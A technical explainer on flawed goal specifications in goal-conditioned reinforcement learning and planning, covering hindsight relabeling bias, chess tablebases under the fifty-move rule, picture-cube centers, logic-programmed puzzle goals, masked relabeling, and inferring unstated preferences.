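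Most of the field's early successes provide little evidence about cases where luck looks like success. Park and colleagues point out that most earlier benchmark tasks were deterministic, while virtually any real environment is random from the agent's point of view because the agent can't observe everything. They added mazes in which black holes send the agent to a randomly chosen exit. One exit is a dead end. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) says this penalizes "lucky" optimism.

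*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, October 2026) describes current methods that still send the agent down routes that succeeded by luck in the recorded data. The paper's method finds the points where recorded paths diverge and avoids those with a branch that leads away from the goal. The largest reported gains are in long tasks with a lot of randomness. In a large maze without black holes, the method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 93% for the best earlier method.

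Contrastive learning has a related bias that doesn't depend on chance. When a robot falls and the episode ends, the program can draw positive examples only from the states before the fall. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training then treats this short future as complete. With a discount of 0.99, a robot that falls just after its tenth step keeps only about 10% of its discounted future, but training still counts its successes in full.

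Li and colleagues correct this by giving short futures less weight and by adding a learned estimate of survival to the score for each action. The average time at the goal rose on all 12 simulated tasks, slightly on three and substantially on nine. For a humanoid robot walking to a goal, it rose from 22 to 266 steps out of 1,000. They had made the walking tasks more hazardous by reducing ground friction, so the gains may be smaller where falls are rare.

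### Comparing predictions with results

An engineer can often detect hindsight bias by recording the agent's prediction at the start of each new attempt and comparing it with the outcome. The attempts have to use commanded goals, not relabeled ones. In the gambling example, the agent would expect about 18 successes in 50 attempts and get about 5. Because the agent tends to choose the actions it overestimates, ordinary use tests its worst errors.

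Schramm and colleagues measured this gap in discounted reward and found that ordinary relabeling led to overestimates in their random environments. A gap doesn't prove that relabeling is the cause, since neural networks and bootstrapping can also inflate values. Retraining with fewer relabeled records would help distinguish these causes. In the example, the estimate would fall from 36% to 18% if the program relabeled half of the data, and to 10% if it relabeled none.

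A policy can be bad even when the gap between predicted and actual reward is small, and it can be good when the gap is large. On the ball-throwing task, USHER predicted less reward than it received but still beat ordinary relabeling by 20 percentage points. Some methods also give no prediction to check. Goal-conditioned supervised learning produces only a policy, and the output of contrastive learning is not a probability of success. An engineer can still measure the success rate of these methods, but a low rate might just mean that the task is hard.

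Comparing the prediction with the result can't reveal a wrong goal, because both depend on the same success test. If someone marks the wrong place as B, an agent without hindsight bias will still correctly predict a 10% chance of reaching it by gambling.

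## Evidence from chess endgames and puzzles

An agent can't tell from its own predictions that its goal is wrong, but comparing exact answers for two versions of a goal can show how much the choice between them matters. Such answers exist for chess endgames, in which only a few pieces remain. They are computed without learning, sampling or estimation, so any difference between two sets of answers comes from the definition of a win.

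### Working backward from checkmate

An *endgame tablebase* lists the result of perfect play for every position with a given set of pieces. The calculation is the corridor rule with an opponent added. Suppose White is trying to win, and let the depth of a position be the number of single moves, called *plies*, until checkmate. Positions in which Black is in checkmate have depth 0, and all others start at infinity. Then

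White to move: depth = 1 + the lowest depth White can move to
Black to move: depth = 1 + the highest depth Black can move to

A position with Black to move therefore gets a finite depth only if every legal move leads to a position that already has one.

*Depth to mate and the 50-move rule* (Huntington and Haworth, 2015) describes two ways to run the calculation. The program can sweep through all positions repeatedly, or it can take moves back from the positions that have just received a depth. A capture leads to an endgame with fewer pieces, so the program has to finish the smaller endgames first. Once the depths stop changing, White cannot force a win from any position whose depth is still infinite.

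### Checkmates that come too late

Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw if each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The most popular endgame tables, by the programmer Eugene Nalimov, give the number of moves to checkmate with best play, but Huntington and Haworth note that the tables do not account for this rule. Checkmate alone is an under-specified goal for a game played under the rule, because it includes checkmates that happen after the opponent could have claimed a draw.

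In one endgame position, White has a king on d2 and bishops on e3 and h5, and Black has a king on e4 and a knight on b1. If White moves first and the fifty-move rule is ignored, White can force mate in 72 moves. But against the best defense, White needs 60 moves to capture the knight, so Black can claim a draw first under that rule.

In *Chess Endgames*, Tamplin and Haworth (2004) published tables that account for the fifty-move rule. These give the number of moves to the next capture, pawn move or checkmate, and list a position as won only if the player can still win under the rule. Comparing them with tables computed without the rule shows exactly how many of the wins listed without it are draws under it. The figures below are for wins by White. White has the pieces named first, and each side also has a king.

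| Endgame | Wins that become draws, White to move | Wins that become draws, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| Two bishops against a knight | 3,993,656 (21%) | 7,852,543 (48%) |
| Two knights against a pawn | 10,684,968 (26%) | 9,495,721 (47%) |
| Two bishops against two knights | 141,874,223 (50%) | 38,562,549 (71%) |
| Queen and pawn against a queen | 28,468 (0.02%) | 22,411 (0.08%) |

The counts treat all positions equally, so they don't show how often players run into the problem. The effect also varies widely between endgames. When a queen plays against a knight and a pawn, only one listed win for the queen's side becomes a draw. *Chess endgames* (Bourzutschky, Tamplin and Haworth, 2005) extended the work to six pieces and found that the rule affects 63 of the 135 endgames without pawns. In one of them, a rook and a knight against two knights, White can need 243 moves to make the first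 capture.

The rule also makes some wins slower. In another 42% of the listed wins with two knights against a pawn and White to move, White still wins but needs longer to reach the next capture or pawn move. No individual win can get faster, because removing states from a goal set never reduces the number of moves needed to reach it. The longest win with two bishops against a knight still fell from 78 moves to 66 in the tables by Huntington and Haworth, because the longer wins had become draws and were no longer listed.

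### A capture that throws away the win

In some positions, a player who follows a table computed without the fifty-move rule gives up a win that was available under the rule. Tamplin and Haworth give an example with White to move, in which White has a king on c2 and bishops on e4 and f4, and Black has a king on a4 and knights on a2 and g6. Without the rule, White's fastest forced mate takes 67 moves and begins by capturing the knight on g6. With two bishops against one knight, White then needs 54 moves to make the next capture, so Black can force a draw under the rule.

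Only moving a bishop to d6 wins under the rule. According to Huntington and Haworth, mate then takes up to 75 moves. The older table correctly shows that White can win, and its depth is off by only eight moves, but its recommended move gives up the win. The same problem arose in the corridor with two accepted ends, where a small error in value sent the agent the wrong way.

Tamplin and Haworth tried three strategies in this position, all of which ignored the fifty-move rule. One minimized the number of moves to mate, another the moves to the next capture or promotion, and the third the moves to the next capture or pawn move. All three led to the losing capture. A player who follows a table that accounts for the rule wins every position that can be won under it.

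### The missing move count

The same arrangement of pieces can be a win or a draw, depending on how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. A full description of the state must include this count, but most endgame tables omit it.

Huntington and Haworth computed the depth to mate for every possible count of plies since the last capture or pawn move. In one position, White has a king on c3 and pawns on e3 and e7, and Black has a king on a2 and a pawn on e2. With the count at zero, White mates in 9 moves. If the count is already 99, White has to move a pawn immediately to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule, and mate then takes 138 moves.

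Other tables avoid the problem by assuming that the count is zero. In 2018, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man extended one such set, the Syzygy tables, to seven pieces. *Chess endgame news* (Haworth, 2019) explains that the set covers about 424 trillion positions and gives five results instead of three. Besides wins, draws and losses, it has "frustrated wins", which the fifty-move rule turns into draws, and the corresponding losses for the other side. In *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, part of the documentation for the python-chess programming library, these are "cursed wins" and "blessed losses", and the results assume that the last move was a capture or a pawn move.

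These labels let the user see where the two definitions of a win differ. But table builders can still choose whether to include the fifty-move rule. Lichess' *Op1* describes tables that the chess website has since added for some eight-piece positions. They give the number of moves to the next capture, promotion or mate, ignoring the fifty-move rule, and the website tells users when the rule might change the result.

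Whether an endgame table should account for the fifty-move rule depends on which version of chess people intend to play. Huntington and Haworth regard the rule as a convenience for players, not an intrinsic part of chess, and want the extremely long wins it rules out to remain part of the game's history. International correspondence chess has in effect suspended the rule for positions with up to six pieces, so tables that ignore it are correct there but wrong in an ordinary tournament. Checking the tables for consistency doesn't show which kind to use, since Tamplin and Haworth ran the same standard test on tables with and without the rule, and both passed.

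### The 2,048 solved states of a picture cube

A Rubik's cube can have the same kind of missing variable. On a picture cube, each face shows an image instead of a plain color, so the center pieces must also be turned the right way. McAleer and colleagues left the centers out of their network's input, which records only the places and orientations of the 20 edge and corner pieces. This loses no information on a plain cube, where a center looks the same whichever way it is turned, but on a picture cube the network's one solved state covers 2,048 different states.

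We can check this number by counting the ways the six centers can be oriented. Each can point in four directions, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. A quarter turn of a face also turns its center by a quarter and moves four corners around in a cycle. This cycle amounts to three swaps, an odd number, so returning all the corners to their original places takes an even number of quarter turns. The quarter turns of the centers must then also add up to an even number. Half of the combinations break this rule, so at most 2,048 are possible.

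All 2,048 can occur. Turning the right face clockwise and then the top face clockwise, 105 times in a row, returns every edge and corner to its place. Since 105 is one more than a multiple of four, the right and top centers each end up a quarter turn clockwise from where they began. The same procedure works for any two neighboring faces. Doing it for right and top, then for right and front, and then undoing it for top and front leaves only a half turn of the right center. Combining such sequences gives any direction for five of the centers and two possible directions for the sixth, for a total of 4⁵ × 2 = 2,048.

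If the learned values are accurate, they give the number of turns to the nearest of these 2,048 states, which is never more than the number needed to finish the picture. But all 2,048 states get the same value, so the values don't measure how much work remains once the edges and corners are in place. On randomly scrambled picture cubes, the solver would report success every time but get all the centers right only once in 2,048 attempts on average.

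More training with the same input wouldn't help. A stricter success test would make the search reject a cube with a misturned center, but the network still couldn't guide the search to one whose centers are all correctly turned. The designer would have to add the centers' orientations to the input and retrain, which would multiply the number of states by 2,048, to about 89 sextillion.

### Describing a goal with facts

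Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal (2024), in *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming*, built a version of DeepCubeA that takes a goal set as input, so the user can change the goal without retraining. A goal is a set of facts, such as "there is a red sticker at position 12", and the goal set contains every state in which all the facts are true. Removing a fact therefore enlarges the goal set or leaves it the same.

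The program creates its training goals from states it has reached:

1. It starts from a random state and makes a random number of random moves, up to 30 for the cube and up to 1,000 for sliding-tile puzzles and Sokoban.
2. It lists all the facts that are true in the state where it ends up.
3. It deletes some of them at random. The remaining facts are the goal.
4. It trains the network's cost estimate for a state and this goal toward 1 plus the lowest estimate among the next states.

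Each training goal is a random selection of facts from the state at the end of the walk, so that state always satisfies it and the goal is reachable. The goal is a single state if the program keeps all the facts, and every state counts as success if it deletes them all. This is hindsight relabeling with a random mask, much like the method Vélez García and colleagues later used for robots.

A state that already satisfies the goal also needs a target of 0, as in DeepCubeA, but the paper's formula omits this.

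With 200 seconds per problem, the solver reached 99.4% of randomly generated goals on the cube. Fast Downward, a general-purpose planning program, reached 31% to 34%, depending on its settings. But the new solver's flexibility came with longer solutions when the goal was the ordinary solved cube. Both it and DeepCubeA solved every test cube, but the new solver found a shortest solution only 35.0% of the time, compared with 60.3% for DeepCubeA. On the 24-tile sliding puzzle, the figures were 55% and 97%. On the 15-tile puzzle, the new solver did slightly better.

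A goal can include only what the available facts can express. For the cube, the facts are the colors at the 54 sticker positions, which don't show which way a center points. So this solver couldn't accept the picture-cube goal either.

### Writing the goal as a logic program

Listing individual stickers is tedious, and someone who wants a certain pattern may not know any state that has it. Agostinelli and colleagues therefore let the user describe the goal with rules in *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming. One rule defines a cross of a given color as a face on which four edge pieces show that color. A program called clingo then looks for a set of facts that satisfies the rules. The system removes unnecessary facts to make the description as general as possible, then searches for a route to a state that fits it.

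Each of the following goals was tested from 100 starting states. A "cup" is a U-shaped pattern, and a "spot" is a center sticker surrounded by eight stickers of one other color.

| Goal | Average moves | Solved | Descriptions tried, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube: fully solved | 24.41 | 100% | 1 |
| Cube: crosses on all six faces, matching the centers | 13.11 | 100% | 1 |
| Cube: checkerboards on two opposite faces | 23.85 | 100% | 1 |
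| Cube: a cup next to a spot | 17.99 | 100% | 27.68 |
| Cube: cups on four faces | 24.33 | 100% | 42.5 |
| Sokoban: no box can move | 35.15 | 100% | 6.37 |
| Sokoban: the boxes form a larger box | 33.77 | 88% | 1.89 |
| Sokoban: boxes at the four corners next to the player | 34.42 | 77% | 1.26 |

Reaching the crosses took about 11 fewer moves than fully solving the cube. Matching crosses on all six faces put every edge piece in place but leave the corners free. There are (8!/2) × 3⁷ = 44,089,920 such states, including the solved cube. Under the minimum rule, a larger goal set should take fewer moves to reach, as it did here. The result is also good evidence that the network learned to estimate the distance to the nearest member of the set, since it was never told which member that was. However, the move counts are for the routes the search found, which may not be the shortest.

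If someone wanted a solved cube but wrote a rule that checked only for crosses, the solver would stop early and report success, almost always with the corners still scrambled.

### When a description admits the wrong states

The facts that clingo finds can be too weak even if the user's rules are right. Suppose the goal is a top face with at least one red sticker and no blue ones. Clingo treats a fact as false if it hasn't listed it, so a single fact that places a red sticker on the top face satisfies the rules. But many real cubes with that red sticker also have a blue one on the top face.

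To catch this, the system lists all the facts about the state the search reached and tests them against the user's rules. If the state passes, the system returns the route. Otherwise, clingo looks for a longer description that keeps every fact in the old one and adds at least one more, and the search starts again. In the example, the new description might place a green sticker where the blue one was.

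This check exposes an under-specified description only if the search ends in one of the wrong states. It also compares the state with the rules, not with what the user had in mind, so it would accept the crosses in place of the solved cube. The experiments with cups provide little evidence about how well the check works. Agostinelli and colleagues report that the rejected descriptions there failed because the search found no route, not because it reached a wrong state.

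### Why a failed search proves little

When the search finds no route, the system bans that description of the goal and tries another. When the goal was cups on four faces, this happened about 41 times for each success, and searching took 85 times as long as when the goal was the solved cube. Agostinelli and colleagues suggest that the banned descriptions may have matched only arrangements that no sequence of turns can produce.

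In Sokoban, the system failed from 12 of the 100 starting states on one goal and from 23 on another. Each time, it had banned every description clingo could find. The paper shows two levels with too little room for either arrangement of boxes, so some of these goals were probably unreachable. But each search could expand at most 50,000 positions and was guided by a network trained only on reachable goals, so a search could also fail because the network's estimates were poor or the limit was too low.

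Banning a description also rules out every longer description that contains the same facts. This is harmless if the original was unreachable, since adding requirements can't make it reachable. But if the search merely ran out of time, the ban may remove descriptions that the solver could have reached.

Agostinelli and colleagues propose training the network on unreachable goals too, so that it learns to give them very high costs. This could save time on hopeless searches, but a high estimate wouldn't prove that a goal is unreachable. A tablebase can prove that White has no forced win because it covers every position. For a puzzle with too many positions to list, a proof needs an argument that covers every possible sequence of moves, like the one showing that no sequence can turn a single center of the cube by a quarter and leave everything else solved.

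## Simulated experiments with flawed goals

A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can list the distance to a goal from every state the way a tablebase does for chess. But a simulator records the whole scene, so researchers can train agents on different versions of a goal and score them all on the same independent test.

### Matching the whole state

Over-specified goals are common partly because one exact state is easy to write down. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Steccanella and Jonsson, 2022), for example, uses a standard task in which a car has to climb a hill. The task normally ends when the car reaches any of a range of states, but the paper's version has a single goal state, with a position of 0.50427865 and a speed of 0.02712902.

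In June 2026, Vélez García and colleagues measured how much such detail hurts performance on tasks from the OGBench benchmark. In the one-cube tasks, 19 of the state's 28 numbers describe the arm and gripper, and the other 9 describe the cube's position and rotation. The official test checks only the three numbers for the cube's position and allows an error of 4 centimeters.

They compared three ways to relabel the recorded data. *Full-state* relabeling requires the agent to match every number in a reached state. *Task* relabeling keeps only the numbers that the official test checks, so someone has to choose them before training. Their own method, Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling, attaches a mask, called a query, to each relabeled step:

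1. Pick a recorded step and a reference state, which can be the current state, a later one or a random one, as in OGBench.
2. Draw a query. It marks every number 15% of the time and a scattered selection another 15%. Otherwise it marks one to four runs of neighboring numbers, each covering 15% to 40% of the state.
3. Use the masked success test described earlier to decide whether the step counts as a success.
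4. Give the network the query along with the current and reference states, replacing the unmarked numbers in both with learned placeholders. The policy also gets the full current state, because it still needs to know where the arm is.
5. Update the network with whatever objective the learning algorithm normally uses.

After training, a user who wants a cube in a certain place marks only its three position numbers.

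Vélez García and colleagues tested five learning algorithms, with five training runs per task. They used the same network sizes and training settings for every kind of relabeling. The table gives success rates on the official tests. The arm figures are averages over five tasks, and in the maze a four-legged robot has to reach a given spot.

| Learner | Arm, full state (%) | Arm, queries (%) | Arm, task variables (%) | Maze, full state (%) | Maze, queries (%) | Maze, task variables (%) |
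|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 24 | 71 | 55 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| State values | 44 | 76 | 82 | 82 | 54 | 91 |
| Action values | 32 | 55 | 74 | 61 | 30 | 65 |
| Contrastive | 11 | 34 | 47 | 21 | 28 | 94 |
| Imitation | 11 | 39 | 45 | 18 | 44 | 54 |

Average success across the 25 combinations of learner and arm task rose from 24.5% with full-state goals to 55.0% with queries. Training on the task's own variables gave 60.6%. Queries beat full-state goals in 24 of the 25 combinations.

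Two mazes with a simple moving point served as a control. The point's state already matches what the test checks, so a query has no irrelevant detail to leave out. Average success was 47.2% with full-state goals, 47.5% with queries and 47.6% with task variables. If the queries had helped merely by adding inputs or variety to the training, success in these mazes should have improved too.

The method also did not need someone to label the state. The default version relies only on the order of the list, in which related numbers tend to be neighbors. A version whose queries marked meaningful groups, such as the gripper or the cube's position, also averaged about 55% on the arm tasks.

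### Where queries made things worse

With the four-legged robot, queries cut success from 82% to 54% for the learner that estimates state values and from 61% to 30% for the one that estimates action values. Both learners did somewhat better with the task's own two variables than with full-state goals, but training on many different queries did more harm than the unnecessary detail in the full-state goals.

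One possible reason is that the official test checks only two of the robot's 29 numbers, while each run of neighboring numbers in a query covers at least four, so the agent would seldom have practiced the exact query used in the test. This can't be the whole explanation, because the cube's position has only three numbers and queries worked very well there. Queries for meaningful groups also left the two learners at 68% and 34%, still below their full-state results. Vélez García and colleagues warn generally that training on mixed queries may cause interference, but they don't isolate the cause of these losses.

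The arm results vary too. On one task with two cubes, the distance learner scored 0% with full-state goals, 49% with queries and only 9% with the task's own variables. On another task, the action-value learner scored 26% with full-state goals, 32% with queries and 88% with task variables. On average, irrelevant requirements hurt performance a lot, but the averages don't predict how much a given learner will gain when a query removes them.

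### A distance that never falls

The distance learner is the easiest to inspect, because its output converts directly into an estimated number of steps, d. Its training target for a state s followed by s′ is

0 if s passes the success test
1 if s fails but s′ passes
the smaller of H and 1 + d(s′) otherwise

where H is a fixed maximum. Vélez García and colleagues plotted the estimate during one attempt in which the robot successfully delivered a cube. With task relabeling, the estimate fell as the cube approached its target. The model trained with queries followed nearly the same curve when they asked it about the cube's position. With full-state goals, the estimate stayed near H throughout, even as the cube arrived.

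When the arm has to fold after reaching the tray, the extra steps add the same amount to every estimate, which leaves the robot's choices unchanged unless the maximum, H, caps the estimates. Suppose H is 100 and matching the rest of the state takes 98 steps once the cube is in place. Every position two or more steps from the tray then has an estimate of 100, and the robot can't tell which way is better. If the robot can never match all 28 numbers closely enough, every estimate ends up at the maximum.

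Even so, this learner passed the official test in 65% of attempts on that task with full-state goals. Its policy imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those that seem to shorten the distance. The plain imitation learner passed in 24%, so the distances probably still contained some useful information.

The usual training measurements would show a problem here but not its cause, because a high distance and few full-state matches could also mean that the task is hard or the training too short. The plot is more informative because it conflicts with the separate fact that the cube is already on its target. An engineer could make the same comparison, but only with a success test different from the one used in training.

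### One agent, seven goals

The official success rate sometimes does not reveal the problem. On the same single-cube task, the action-value learner scored 93% with full-state goals. Vélez García and colleagues therefore gave trained agents several other goals, using reference states that had not appeared in training. The full-state agent always aimed for the whole reference state, while the other agent received a query for the part that counted.

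| What has to match | Full-state agent (%) | Agent with queries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cube's position, official goals | 93 | 100 |
| Cube's position in the air | 65 | 99 |
| Cube's rotation on the table | 58 | 57 |
| Cube's position and rotation | 52 | 29 |
| Gripper's position | 78 | 98 |
| Gripper's position and rotation | 72 | 99 |
| Gripper's position, rotation and opening | 59 | 85 |

No agent was retrained between rows. The agent with queries did much better on four of the seven goals, but a designer who looked only at the official test would not have seen this.

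A perfect agent would succeed at least as often when it had to match only the cube's position and rotation as when it also had to match the arm, so the drop from 52% to 29% is a learning error. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the data may cover such goals poorly or that the two requirements may interfere with each other. Whatever the cause, a designer who compared masks to find out which requirements make a task harder could draw the wrong conclusion.

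### Learning from examples what matters

A mask can only include or exclude a number. It can't ask for a cube to be in a box wherever the box happens to be. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, had already proposed a goal description that can. They replaced the goal state with a probability distribution over states and rewarded the agent for reaching likely ones. For the simplest kind, a Gaussian or bell-shaped distribution, the reward is

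r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where μ is the average desired state and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how much each number may vary and which numbers vary together. If the numbers vary independently, each one contributes −½ (s − μ)² / σ², where σ is its typical spread. Suppose the cube's position has a spread of 1 centimeter and the hand's has a spread of 50. A 3-centimeter error then costs 4.5 for the cube and 0.0018 for the hand.

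The covariance can also describe a relationship. Suppose the box's position b has an average of μ and a spread of 50 centimeters along a line, while the cube's position x is always within about 1 centimeter of the box. The reward works out to

r = −½ [ (b − μ)² / 2500 + (x − b)² ]

The penalty for a 10-centimeter shift is 0.02 if the box and cube slide together, but 50 if only the cube moves and the box stays at its average position.

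Nasiriany and colleagues point out that every reward that depends only on the state corresponds to some distribution, up to a constant. A single Gaussian can't represent all of these rewards, so they also tried a mixture of four Gaussians for tasks with several acceptable places, and a neural network for images.

The program can fit the covariance to 30 to 50 examples of finished tasks, so the designer doesn't have to write it by hand. If the arm is in a different pose each time, its pose has a large variance and hardly affects the reward. The program also sets entries of Σ⁻¹ smaller than 0.25 to zero, so a state variable that varies independently of the others with a standard deviation above 2 units drops out of the reward.

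During training, the method relabels a step by using a state the agent reached as the new mean and picking a covariance at random from the stored data. Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling is similar but uses a random mask instead of a random covariance.

### How well the examples worked

Nasiriany and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In one, an arm had to put a red object into a box and ignore three others. In another, the agent had to move an object to any one of four places, and in the third it worked from images and had to ignore visual distractions. In learning curves averaged over five runs, the method often did about as well as an agent given the true reward. It consistently beat VICE, which trains a classifier to recognize finished tasks. They note that VICE's developers had used hundreds or thousands of examples, so the 30 to 50 used here may have been too few.

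Longer tasks, such as moving four blocks into a box, required several steps in order. For each step, the researchers supplied pairs of states, one with that step's block in place and one with the whole task finished. The program used these pairs to work out which intermediate states to aim for when given a new final arrangement. The agent completed more of these steps than one that used hindsight relabeling and aimed for the final arrangement from the start.

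This comparison doesn't show how much the flexible goals contributed, because the rival agent had no help dividing the task into steps. It also received a graded reward, which Andrychowicz and colleagues had found prevented learning on similar tasks.

Examples can also bring back the original mistake. If the arm is folded to the left in all 30 examples, the spread in its pose is close to zero, and the program treats that pose as one of the strictest requirements. Training would not reveal the mistake, because the reward comes from the fitted distribution and rises as the agent gets better at folding its arm. But the designer could catch it before training by reading the fitted spreads and questioning a very small number next to "elbow angle". This check doesn't work for the image version, because its learned numbers have no obvious meaning.

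### What an unbroken vase suggests

Under-specified goals need the opposite repair, which is to add a requirement that the designer forgot. Examples of success may not help if nobody thinks to record the relevant part of the scene. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, looked for missing requirements in the state of the room when the robot arrived.

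In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to say that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be less likely if she didn't care about it.

The method scores a state by multiplying features, such as the number of broken vases, by weights θ and adding the results. It then estimates Alice's weights in four steps:

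1. Assume that Alice acted for T steps before the robot arrived and usually, though not always, chose the better actions.
2. For a given θ, work out the probability p(s₀ | θ) that Alice's actions would have left the room in its present state, s₀. This means adding up the probabilities of every possible history that ends there.
3. Adjust θ to make that probability as high as possible, while a prior discourages extreme weights.
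4. Combine the result with the instruction: θ(final) = θ(Alice) + λ θ(specified), where λ sets the balance between them.

To see roughly how strong the evidence is, suppose a careless person breaks the vase on half of all trips across the room and a careful person never does. After one trip, an intact vase is twice as likely if Alice is careful. After ten trips, it is 1,024 times as likely. If Alice's route never goes near the vase, it will be intact either way, so the robot can't learn from it whether she is careful.

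### The grid-world results

Shah and colleagues compared four approaches in small grid worlds. The first follows the instruction literally. The second adds a penalty for any change to the features of the starting state. The third penalizes actions that make other states harder to reach than they would be if the robot had done nothing. The fourth infers people's preferences from the state of the room.

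| Task | Literal instruction | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare a vase on the way to a door | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Spare a moving toy train as well | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Pick apples without an instruction | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Keep a train supplied with batteries, as instructed | Succeeded | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeded |
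| Keep the train supplied without an instruction | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Spare a vase that was never on Alice's route | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

The robot with a penalty for change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple task, the robot found two apples in a basket and inferred that Alice wanted more. In the battery task, it found one battery missing and the train still running. It inferred both that Alice wanted a working train and that she disliked having batteries around, since either preference would explain the scene almost equally well. The robot behaved correctly here, but its mistaken inference about batteries could cause problems in a house where they were for something else.

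The robot walked over the last vase when the program was given Alice's exact starting point. No sensible route from there went near the vase, so the program gave the vase almost no weight. When the program instead treated every starting point as equally likely, it included routes on which Alice would have had to avoid the vase, and the robot avoided it. Less information led to a better result, but the extra evidence came from routes that Alice never took.

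The assumed length of Alice's activity also matters. If it is too short, almost any preference could explain the scene. If it is too long, the program still learns what not to break, but it underestimates positive preferences, because picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests that someone doesn't want apples very much.

The method needs a correct model of how actions change the world, a world small enough to list every state, and handwritten features. Shah and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and present the work as a proof of concept. The features are a particular problem because the robot can learn to protect vases only if someone has already listed a feature such as "number of broken vases", which leaves the method to find only the weight. The method also misses conditions that people value but didn't create, and Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere.

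A robot that tramples the vase still reaches the purple door and earns all of its specified reward, so ordinary training measurements would not have revealed the missing requirement. The researchers could see the damage only because they had written a second, true reward for scoring. They also tuned λ for each method, but a designer who has forgotten about the vase has no obvious score to tune it by.

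Shah and colleagues suggest that if the inferred weights conflict with the instruction, the robot could tell Alice and ask what to do. That would help with the first vase but not the last one, where the inferred weight is close to zero and so the robot has no conflict to report.

### Targets that do not exist

Unreachable goals can come from the agent as well as its designer. Some planning agents use a network to generate intermediate targets, and some of those targets can be impossible. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a grid game where the agent has to collect a sword and a shield, avoid lava and defeat a monster. The agent can't drop either item after picking it up.

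They distinguish targets that the agent can reach from two kinds that it can't. A *nonexistent* target, such as a picture of the grid with no agent in it, isn't a state of the game. A *cut-off* target is a real state that the agent can't reach from its present one. For example, once the agent has the sword, every state without the sword is cut off, although it would have been a sensible target a moment earlier.

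In the main experiment, about 3% of the proposed targets were nonexistent and about 5% were cut off. If a plan needs three targets and each has an 8% chance of being impossible, about 22% of such plans contain at least one impossible target. A planner that looks for short routes may do even worse, because an impossible target can look like a shortcut.

### Why reached states cannot teach impossibility

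An agent could avoid bad targets by estimating how many steps it would need to reach each one and rejecting those that are too far away. Hindsight relabeling could be used to train this estimate, but its usual form takes targets only from later in the same episode. The agent reached all of those targets, so the training data contains no unreachable ones.

Suppose the agent is holding the sword, and the proposed target shows it two squares to the left without the sword. In the training data, positions two squares apart were usually about two steps apart. The network may therefore estimate a distance of two steps, although the true distance is infinite. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

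Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the distance D from a state s to a target g, using the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

The distance from s′ is 0 if s′ reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends there without reaching it. If no state reaches the target, the estimated distance keeps rising, as DeepCubeA's does for a pit with no way out. The rise is useful here because it gives the agent a reason to reject the target.

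The network outputs probabilities for different numbers of steps instead of one average. A planner can then compute the chance of arriving within one step, or within ten, from the same network.

The rule works only if impossible targets appear in training, so Zhao and colleagues changed the mix of training targets. Half still came from the same episode. A quarter came from other episodes of the same task, which included many states that can't be reached from the current one. The last quarter came from the network that proposes targets, so that the estimator could learn about the kinds of nonexistent states it would be given in use.

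Taking targets from other episodes is close to the *random* choice that Andrychowicz and colleagues found least useful for teaching a robot to push and lift. Such targets can still be valuable for learning which goals are out of reach, even if they are poor practice for reaching goals. But when Zhao and colleagues used states from other episodes to train the network that proposes targets, the network proposed more cut-off targets, so they trained it only on later states from the same episode.

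### The effect of rejecting bad targets

Zhao and colleagues added the estimator to three kinds of agent. Skipper builds a map from several proposed targets and picks a route. LEAP plans a single chain of targets, so one bad target can ruin the whole plan. Dyna updates its values using imagined next states instead of planning routes. With the estimator, Dyna skipped an update if the imagined state had less than a 5% chance of being one step away.

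The researchers trained Skipper and LEAP on 50 versions of a game and tested them on 80 new ones of varying difficulty. Over 20 training runs, the estimator greatly reduced the distance errors for impossible targets. The agents chose such targets less often and succeeded more often in the new games. Dyna also performed better, though they tested it only on its training games. They report most of these effects as curves without exact figures.

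Zhao's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compares the mixtures in more detail. A second game has no sword or shield to collect, so no target can become unreachable, and Skipper did best there with extra targets from the proposing network. In the sword game, Skipper did best with extra targets from other episodes, while LEAP did best with the proposing network's targets, probably because they also improved its estimates for reachable targets. LEAP failed so often on the 12 × 12 version of the sword game that Zhao used an 8 × 8 version instead.

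An agent can also get examples of failure by learning about every goal after every step. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, do this for a list of 512 conditions in a video game, such as having one piece of wood. Training was only 34% slower than with one goal per step, while relabeling each step 512 times would have been 264 times slower than their method. The agent trains even on conditions it has never met, because the choice of goals no longer depends on what it reached. But the method needs a finite list, so it can't prepare the agent for a nonexistent target that another network invents later. The researchers didn't test it on impossible goals.

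### What a feasibility check can miss

Zhao and colleagues prove that removing the impossible states from a goal set doesn't change the chance of reaching the set. A goal set is therefore impossible only if every state in it is impossible.

An under-specified goal can make an unreachable goal look reachable. Suppose a robot is supposed to put a cube on a tray, but someone has taken the tray away. If the success test checks only that the cube overlaps the tray's old place in the camera image, the robot can still pass by holding the cube in front of the camera. Even a perfect feasibility estimate would then rate the goal as reachable.

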